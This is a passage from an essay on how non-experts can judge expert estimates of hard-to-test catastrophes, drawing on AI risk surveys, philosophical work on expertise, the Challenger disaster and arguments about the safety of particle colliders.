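Some of these objections can be checked against the results. The question about extremely bad outcomes contained the assumption Dietterich objected to, but the three extinction questions did not, and their medians were no lower. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority had little effect on the estimates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the last page. She responded to the objection about funding by saying that the group spent much of the money on paying respondents about 50 dollars each, which would make little sense if it wanted a biased sample.

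Eighty-five per cent of the researchers did not respond, and they may be less worried than those who did. About 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent. If about 49 per cent of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone on the list would still be at least 5 per cent. The result would therefore hold if non-respondents were somewhat less worried, but not if they were much less worried. Grace's best evidence that they are not much less worried comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part in order to spread alarm, and their median was also 5 per cent.

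Response rates are easy to misread because they can count either the people who began a survey or only the responses analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 per cent for their survey, while Grace puts the same survey's rate at 4 per cent. The team sent 99,516 invitations. People began 7,595 surveys, which gives 7.6 per cent, and the team analysed 4,260, which gives 4.3 per cent. The comparable rates for the AI Impacts survey are 15 per cent, counting everyone who entered any answer, and 14 per cent, counting those who reached the end. AI Impacts had the higher rate by either measure, but O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader population that included people who apply AI in other sciences.

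Which group is surveyed can matter more than the response rate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, several groups answered the same question. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts.

The table's highest estimate for extinction or disempowerment comes from the most strongly selected group. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 per cent and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question did not mention AI. Some respondents did not think disempowerment would necessarily be a disaster,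 and one of them put extinction itself below 10 per cent. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who tended to share an outlook, circulated memos by prominent members of the group, and then polled them. The organisers accepted that the meeting drew on people with similar views, but thought that many had made up their minds well before reading any memos.

People who find an argument for catastrophe weak rarely spend their careers on it, so a group of people who do would be worried whether the argument was good or bad. They have also thought about the question far longer than most AI researchers. A layperson can't tell from the group's median estimate how much of its worry comes from this selection and how much from longer thought. But she can treat the estimate as the opinion of people the argument has already persuaded, and look elsewhere for an estimate of how many informed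 people it fails to persuade.

When a survey was taken matters too, because opinion about AI changes quickly. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026, but their respondents had answered almost two years earlier. Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines even odds of beating people at every task became thirteen years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of the longest software tasks that any AI model would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes, and the median expert's forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR announced a model that managed 3.1 hours.

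### Signatures and public warnings

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. Common Dreams quoted Coxon accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon also claimed that many colleagues in the industry privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) summarised Coxon's complaint: the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of its race towards superintelligence.

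A day later, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that prominent figures in the field had backed Coxon. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This warning is serious but weaker than the claim Coxon attributed to colleagues, because it doesn't mention everyone dying and even a 2 per cent risk can be meaningful.

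Equally eminent people reject warnings of this kind. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for work on the methods behind modern AI, argued in an interview well before Coxon resigned that the dangers of rogue superintelligence were overstated. He expected developers to manage them through gradual improvement and countermeasures. A journalist can nearly always find famous researchers on either side, so a layperson can learn from a list of backers that the warning has respectable support, but can learn little about how common the view is. Coxon's remark about private fears is a claim about how common the view is, and an anonymous survey of staff would test it better than more public statements would.

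Large petitions have the same limitation. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. This shows that some people inside the industry are concerned too. Estimating the share of experts who agree would require knowing how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign, and why. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could also have signed as a precaution, because the statement asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

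### Disagreement and lack of study

Commentators often say that there is no expert consensus. This may mean that people have studied the question and reached different conclusions, or that hardly anyone has studied it. Hardwig's advice to suspend belief when experts disagree was meant for the first case. In the second, a layperson who reports that "experts disagree" gives the guesses of busy people more weight than they deserve.

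Part of the dispute over AI is a real disagreement among people who have thought about it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from interviews on a popular technology podcast, and had two people check a sample. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and judged that 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other. The speakers seldom disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligent AI uncontrollable, both regarded extinction as unacceptable and had similar views of what current systems could do. They differed over how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, so the 82 per cent does not measure disagreement in the field,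 but the study identifies the questions the two sides would have to settle.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly traced the disagreement about loss of control to conflicting expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will use them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the capabilities that loss of control would require, but not at a sufficient level. They found that expert opinion on its likelihood still varied greatly, as it had in the 2025 report. A layperson can conclude that experts disagree mainly about future systems, not present ones, and have no agreed probability for loss of control.

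Many AI researchers also seem not to have studied the question. Only about 10 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same 5 per cent median, which is good evidence against a biased sample but also a reason to doubt that the figure rests on expertise. Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts largely accepts this. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and values them mainly because they refute the once common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

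Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that some questions have no relevant field of experts. One is when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. Answering it takes some knowledge of machine learning, neuroscience, economics, history and probability theory, and no job or degree covers all of these. AI researchers know part of the answer, but Karnofsky compared relying on them alone to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, because building a technology and predicting its effects are different skills. The question might not suit a university department either, because it is more like forecasting an election than doing political science.

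Karnofsky sympathised with a sceptic who finds all this too wild. The sceptic doesn't trust herself to assess the arguments, and notices that the people discussing them are few, alike and inclined to see their own era as uniquely important. She proposes to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached the kind of consensus that exists on climate change. Karnofsky agreed with her description of the discussion and gave three reasons against waiting:

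- A field may take decades to form, and transformative AI could arrive sooner. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science did not yet exist, it would have been a bad idea to wait for climate science before trying to cut them.
- Taking the hypothesis seriously is the best way to find out what is wrong with it. Karnofsky's colleagues had written technical reports and paid outside experts to review them without finding a fatal flaw, but people with a decisive objection may not bother to publish it while the idea remains obscure.
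- A rule of ignoring every claim that lacks a robust consensus would make its followers late to every important discovery. If everyone followed it, no new idea could ever become accepted.

These reasons support investigating the hypothesis more than they support believing it. Waiting for climate science would have been very harmful only if greenhouse gases were in fact dangerous, and urgency does not make a prediction more probable. That reviewers found no fatal flaw is some evidence, but how much depends on how hard they looked and who chose them. Karnofsky's organisation had commissioned the reports, as the essay openly states. Karnofsky also acknowledges that following the third reason increases the risk of self-delusion. Someone who accepts every alarming idea she can't refute will recognise a few real dangers early but will also believe in many false ones.

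Karnofsky's sceptic would have more sources to consult today than in 2021. The regular forecasting panels, the Delphi study and the international reports are attempts to build the missing field. They have added many more critics and clearer questions, but nobody has yet been able to compare their long-range estimates of catastrophe with actual outcomes.

### Experts outside their own field

A question that belongs to no single field attracts experts from neighbouring ones. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes "trespassers", people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. Ballantyne's examples include Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease against the view of medical researchers. Competence in a field requires both its evidence and the skill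 to interpret it, and a trespasser may lack either. Trespassers often don't notice what they lack, because it takes some training in a subject to see what is difficult about it.

Ballantyne thinks the danger of trespassing is greatest with questions he calls hybridised, which require combining the evidence and methods of several fields. The chance of an AI catastrophe is one of these. In Carlsmith's six-step argument, machine-learning researchers are well placed to judge whether powerful systems are possible, but economists know more about the incentives to build them. Whether a disaster would grow until people had permanently lost control depends partly on how governments and armies would respond. Anyone who gives a probability for the whole argument is trespassing on some field outside their own. This applies as much to the computer scientist who calls the risk of catastrophe absurd as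 to the one who expects extinction. Eminence in one field can make the problem worse by giving a person confidence in the others.

People don't need a degree in the right subject to have a say. Skills sometimes carry over from one field to another, and a ban on trespassing would stop everyone from commenting on a hybridised question. Ballantyne recommends more modesty and more collaboration across fields. A layperson can apply the idea by giving an expert's word different weight on different claims. Coxon, for example, worked at both of the companies in question and is a good witness to how they behave, but that experience helps much less in judging whether a superhuman system could kill everyone by 2030.

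The dispute over laboratory-made influenza shows how an expert can step outside their field within a single calculation. Fouchier knew more than almost anyone about how flu viruses pass between ferrets, and a layperson had good reason to accept his account of the ferret experiments. But his mistake about the US infection records was statistical, and a competent statistician who knew nothing about flu could have caught it.

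## Judging whether an expert consensus deserves trust

Suppose a layperson finds that nearly all experts agree that a new type of reactor is safe. Their agreement is strong evidence if they have each checked the claim, but weak evidence if most are repeating an official figure. She can't redo their work to find out which is true, so she has to rely on indirect evidence.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that can help a novice decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe: the arguments they exchange, how many other experts take each side, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. For risks that are hard to test, arguments and interests remain useful, but credentials and track records lose most of their value. The number of experts on each side helps only under a condition that is hard to check.

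### Goldman's evidence on hard-to-test risks

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. Only someone who knows astronomy can say today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore learn that a person is good at such predictions without learning how to make them. When a predicted catastrophe is hard to test, the answer may never come, or may come too late, so the novice has to rely on the expert's record on smaller predictions. If engineers designed a seal not to leak and it leaks on several flights, anyone can see that they made a mistake, even though no accident has followed.

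Goldman describes credentials as a form of agreement. Established members of a field certify that a newcomer has mastered its methods and accepts its basic facts. This is strong evidence of expertise if the methods are known to work, but a whole profession can have impressive credentials and doubtful expertise, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued about mental health professionals. A doctorate in reactor safety shows that someone can build an accident tree correctly, but not that accident trees give the right probability for the worst accident.

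Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't prove the companies' studies were wrong, because companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. But a reader learns little when a company-funded study doesn't reach an unfavourable conclusion, since nearly all of them don't.

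Interests matter even more when no series of accidents will expose a biased estimate. They can affect both sides, since a manufacturer wants to sell its product and a researcher who studies a danger may need grants that depend on people fearing it. Goldman worried more about a bias shared by a whole field, because it would affect the experts, the colleagues who agree with them and the people who award their credentials. Yudkowsky addresses a similar worry when he judges institutional adequacy by considering whether anyone in a system gains from getting the answer right.

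Arguments can help even a novice who can't judge their premises. If one expert rebuts each of her opponent's points and the opponent never answers hers, that is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman distinguishes this from sounding quick and fluent, which a well-coached witness can do without knowing much. Novices can compare rebuttals without waiting for a catastrophe to settle who was right, so the method works on hard-to-test risks. In the dispute over laboratory-made influenza, a reader who knew no virology could still see that Lipsitch and Inglesby had a specific answer to Fouchier's use of the infection records. But the method works only when the two sides reply to each other, and institutions often issue reassurances without publishing any argument for them.

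### Anderson's criteria and the problem of status

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, wanted criteria that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web could apply. She recommends first judging whether each person has expertise, is honest and responds to competent critics, then checking whether those who pass agree.

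Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and those who regularly publish in the field, to the field's leaders, who may have won major prizes. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data and misleading quotation. People fail the test of responsiveness if they avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats that there are none. A layperson who has never heard of these fossils can see that the second statement doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

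Anderson tested the criteria on climate change. A simple web search led to an encyclopaedia article, which led to a survey of the scientific literature by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. Of the papers surveyed, 75 per cent endorsed or took for granted the view that humans were warming the climate, 25 per cent took no position, and none rejected it. Anderson concluded that ordinary people could easily establish that a consensus existed.

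Worsnip objects that these criteria rest largely on status, so they will not persuade anyone who thinks the institutions that confer it are biased. Someone who believes journals suppress sceptical papers will regard the lack of such papers as further proof of suppression. The objection is strong against the ranking of expertise and official reports, but much weaker against the fossil example, where nobody's rank matters.

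Some of these criteria count against people who raise an early alarm about risks that are hard to test. Anderson distrusts those who go to the press or to politicians before making their case to other experts, but an employee who discovers a danger inside a company may have no journal to send it to. She also advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms. Karnofsky's objections to waiting could be raised against this advice.

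### Why copied opinions don't add up

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their shared beliefs make each follower exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion gains no further evidence for it by learning that a thousand followers share it. More generally, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong.

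Numbers make this clearer. Suppose an inspector calls 80 per cent of safe reactors safe, but also 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and a layperson starts with even odds that a particular reactor is safe. If the inspector approves it, her credence should rise to 80 per cent. What she should then make of a colleague's approval depends on how the colleague reached it:

- If the colleague is equally accurate and inspected the reactor separately, her credence should rise to 94 per cent.
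- If the colleague read the inspector's report and checked parts of it, and would endorse 90 per cent of correct approvals and 60 per cent of mistaken ones, it should rise to 86 per cent.
- If the colleague endorses 90 per cent of the inspector's approvals whether or not they are correct, it should stay at 80 per cent.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey replied that real experts are rarely like the guru's followers. They check some of one another's work and decide whether a view is worth passing on, so their agreement nearly always carries some extra weight. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her point with an exam where one student copies another's answer. If the copier first made sure that the other student was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. Goldman had already allowed for much of this. He counted an expert as partly independent if she listened to a colleague's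 reasons, looked for objections and found that the objections failed. He thought outsiders could often presume that scientists do this. He and Lackey therefore disagree mostly about how much experts check one another's work.

A check also has to be able to catch the error in question. Barnett imagines two methods for telling the sex of a chicken, each right 90 per cent of the time. One person uses the bird's head movements, while millions of others use its strut. Nobody ever misapplies either method. If the millions say that a chicken is male and the one person says it is female, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the strut-watchers will always agree with one another. Similarly, engineers who all use the same accident tree will catch one another's arithmetical mistakes, but a thousand of them can overlook a kind of failure missing from the tree.

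Most groups of experts are neither copies of one person nor fully independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If *n* experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number is

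n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/*m*. If the errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, because the shared part of the error does not cancel out. Setting the two equal gives the formula for the equivalent number of independent experts, *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). By this formula, 100 experts with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. Adding another 900 of the same kind raises the figure only to 4.98, and it can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 5. If the correlation among the original 100 fell to 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 17. A layperson therefore gains more from finding a few experts who use a different method than from finding hundreds more who use the same one.

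Nobody can measure the correlation between experts' errors in estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe, because the errors are unknown. But there are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled agreement between judges and found that it depends heavily on how correlated their pieces of information are. Two experts who have never met and who look at different data can therefore make the same mistake. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, adds that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, which could push all their estimates in one direction.

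Close agreement may not be a sign of accuracy. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' numerical estimates with the values later found, and concluded that agreement within a panel does not predict how well the panel performs. Some errors were so large that averages could not be relied on to come close to the truth. The finding applies to panels asked for numbers, so it doesn't discredit a consensus built on decades of varied research. But a layperson should not be reassured merely because ten experts give similar probabilities for a disaster.

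### When agreement indicates knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), suggests looking for the best explanation of a consensus. Experts may agree because they know the answer, but also because they share a bias or want to appear united against an opponent. Miller thinks knowledge is the most likely explanation if the experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms, if several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and if the experts are socially diverse. Diversity makes the other explanations less plausible. For example, an industry's interests can't easily explain a conclusion that its critics also accept. Shared meanings matter because experts who agree that a reactor is safe may have different risks in mind.

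In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes emphasises how a community criticises its members' claims and whether it includes people likely to notice what the others miss. In one of her cases, the physician Edward Clarke argued in 1873 that higher education would damage women's reproductive health. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women in American medicine, pointed out how little evidence he had, which her male colleagues were badly placed to notice.

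The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that some kinds of disagreement among experts should reassure a layperson. If experts argue openly about many questions in their field, their agreement on the rest is probably not just conformity. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), he argues that experts serve the public better by drawing their own conclusions from the evidence than by deferring to one another. Experts can't always meet this ideal, because some research, such as the particle physics Hardwig describes, is impossible without deference among them.

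Hard-to-test risks rarely meet Miller's condition about evidence, because there is little evidence of any kind about the catastrophe itself. Claims about the steps leading to it can come closer to meeting the condition. For example, experts might know from several kinds of test how a rubber seal behaves in the cold, even if none of them knows the probability that a spacecraft will explode.

### Communities that share a warning

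The opinions of people who believe a warning can be as dependent on one another as those of people who believe a reassurance. Yudkowsky has greatly influenced the community that worries about extinction from AI, and some of its members have argued about whether they deferred to him too much. If a hundred people put the risk at 30 per cent because they trust his judgement, a layperson has learned only one person's opinion. The 59 people polled at the Summit on Existential Security are a milder case of this dependence. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, their combined forecast would be about as informative as that of two independent forecasters.

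This is not evidence that the warning is false, since a guru's followers are right whenever the guru is. But it means a layperson should look at the original argument and at how people came to accept it. Someone who set out to refute the argument and ended up persuaded counts for more than someone who joined the community and picked up its estimates. Members can help by saying which opinions they worked out themselves and which they borrowed. Borrowed skepticism should be discounted too, as when a computer scientist who has never studied the question dismisses the warning because everyone in the department does.

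### The space shuttle Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. In *The Cause of the Accident*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. NASA's managers put it at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two of them ended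 in the loss of the crew, a rate of about 1 in 68.

The technical staff did not all agree either. For a failure of the main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, Feynman collected these estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
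| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Before the accident, an outsider could have learned almost nothing from the shuttle's own record. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but even with a 1 in 100 risk on each flight, there was a 79 per cent chance of such a run. The record of other rockets was more informative. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, and a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of such rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably beyond the technology of the time. Launch failures are hard to hide, so an outsider could have made a rough count and questioned whether NASA was really a thousand times more reliable than everyone else.

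NASA argued in a 1985 safety analysis that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman could not tell whether this meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. A reader with no training in rocketry can see that needing the shuttle to be safe is not evidence that it is safe. An outsider also knew that NASA depended on public money. Feynman thought that management might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect this funding, although he allowed that they might have sincerely believed their figure.

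She could not have found out about the seals, since even NASA's most senior shuttle managers did not know how serious the problem was. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how NASA placed a formal constraint on launches after a seal failed in 1985, and how Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived it for six flights in a row. The managers at the top two levels of the launch review had never heard of the constraint or the waivers. Officials at four levels certified that Challenger was ready, and their paperwork, several inches thick, did not mention the seals. The people at the top could check only what the people below had passed on, so the four certifications gave less assurance than four separate checks would have. According to the commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, NASA's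 briefings to management had also played down the growing problems with the joint.

The forecast for the morning of the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C). That was the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, and on that flight hot gas had leaked past the main seals and left soot. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold rubber would move too slowly to close the gap. NASA managers pointed out that another flight had leaked at 75°F, and asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger. He could not. These objections were reasonable because the data were thin. George Hardy of the Marshall center said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

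Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that a rocket was ready to fly, but this time its staff were trying to prove that it would not work. Feynman pointed out that they could never have proved this. Five of the joints held the next morning, so a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong.

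Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. The next morning, William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but that the matter was settled. He took this to be "a unanimous position". He told the Presidential Commission that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

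The agreement was also partly circular. Hardy would launch only if Thiokol approved, and Thiokol's managers approved only after hearing what Hardy and Mulloy thought of their first recommendation. Mason denied that the pressure had much influence on him, but NASA still could not treat Thiokol's approval as an independent opinion.

Of the kinds of evidence Goldman lists, status and the shuttle's record of success favoured the managers, while their interests and the quality of the arguments counted against them. One case can't show that interests and arguments are always better guides. Challenger is famous because the engineers were right, and commissions don't investigate cases where managers overrule a worried engineer and nothing goes wrong.

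### Signs of a checked consensus

NASA's record also shows why a layperson should judge particular claims instead of whole institutions. Feynman strongly criticised the agency's risk estimates, but he praised the shuttle's flight software just as strongly. The programmers tested their own work, and then a separate group tested it again as a suspicious customer would. That group had found errors only about six times, and NASA carefully investigated the origin of each one. Someone who trusted NASA about its software but not about accident risk would have been right about both.

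Several signs can help an outsider tell a checked consensus from an institution's official position, but each can mislead:

- People whose job is to find faults have looked for them and found some. If they report very few, the work may be excellent, as it was with the software, or they may share the designers' assumptions.
- The institution explains how it reached its figure. NASA's management did not, but a long and detailed calculation can also be wrong.
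- The people who do the work give roughly the same estimate as the people who speak for the institution. At NASA the two differed by a factor of a thousand. But people can be too optimistic about their own work, and Rocketdyne's engineers put the risk from their engines at about a thirtieth of the Marshall engineers' figure.
- Groups with different methods and opposing interests reach the same conclusion. An outsider should still look up where each group got its data, because they may all be relying on one old measurement.
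- Dissenters speak openly and get specific answers. Silence proves little, as the end of Thiokol's telephone call shows. Loud dissent can mislead too, because a company can pay for it, and Anderson advises laypeople to accept an established consensus even if a handful of scientists reject it.

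## Checking an argument for or against a catastrophe

Experts who have carefully checked one another's work can still all accept an argument that contains a mistake. This matters most when the argument gives a catastrophe a very small probability. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument has a serious flaw is probably much greater than one in a billion, because among a billion equally convincing arguments, many would be wrong.

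Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), so the reader has to estimate the other terms. Ord and colleagues imagine an argument that looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and suppose that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first half of the sum is then about one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

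Nearly all of that total comes from the reader's two guesses. If she put the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument at only one in a million, the total would be two in a billion, close to the report's estimate. The formula sets a minimum for her own estimate, equal to the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, but it doesn't correct the report's estimate by itself.

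Doubt of this kind hardly changes a moderate estimate. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. They also consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimated risk. That is true in general, but when a report gives a probability close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

"Probing the Improbable" bases its estimate that one argument in a thousand is flawed partly on how often journals retract articles. Cokol and colleagues had found about 6 retractions per 100,000 biomedical articles, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions are only a rough guide, because many flawed articles are never retracted. The error rate may also be lower for a report on whether a physics experiment could destroy the Earth, since such a report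 attracts far more critics than an ordinary medical article and physics may have fewer errors than medicine.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. She builds a model by choosing which bodies to include and measuring their positions, speeds and masses, and then she calculates the path. The theory and the model don't have to be perfectly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. The argument is sound if all three parts hold up:

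P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and think one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

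A failure of theory is harder to guard against because nobody at the time knows what is missing. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not allow for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered.

The 1954 Castle Bravo test is an example of a model error. Designers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted that their bomb would explode with the force of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it reached 15. They understood nuclear physics well but had left out a reaction. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* explains that fast neutrons break up lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which produces tritium and increases the supply of neutrons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

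The designers had given a range, and the true figure was almost twice the top of it. A range usually covers only recognized uncertainties, such as how efficiently a known reaction will run. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have helped, and neither would assuming the worst value for every quantity in the model.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists have published detailed arguments that particle colliders are safe, and other people have found mistakes in them, so colliders are a good case for testing the formula. A collider accelerates beams of particles and smashes them together. The worries began with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and returned before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started its more powerful Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Critics feared three things above all:

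- A collision might make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. It might turn every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had converted the whole planet.
- A collision might make a microscopic black hole that settled inside the Earth and slowly swallowed it.
- A collision might knock empty space into a lower-energy state. This change, called *vacuum decay*, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

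The usual reassurance about particle colliders is that the Earth has survived similar collisions in nature. Some cosmic rays, which are particles from space, hit the Earth with more energy than any collider can produce. CERN's own review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of a Large Hadron Collider collision had struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. The Earth had therefore survived the equivalent of the collider's whole experimental programme about a hundred thousand times, and the Sun about a billion times.

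This argument has a gap, which Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. A collider smashes two beams together head-on, so a heavy new particle may come out moving slowly. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A dangerous object made by a cosmic ray might therefore fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay behind. A reader without training in physics can understand this gap once a critic has described it, but closing it takes a lot of physics.

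#### The strangelet estimate

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), estimated the risk from strangelets by considering collisions between two cosmic rays in open space. Some of these would leave a strangelet moving slowly. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow it further, and it would eventually end up in a newly forming star. If it were dangerous, it would convert the star into strange matter, and astronomers would see something like a supernova. Supernovae are rare, so dangerous strangelets must be rarer still. This gave a risk of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year that the Brookhaven collider ran.

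Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk.

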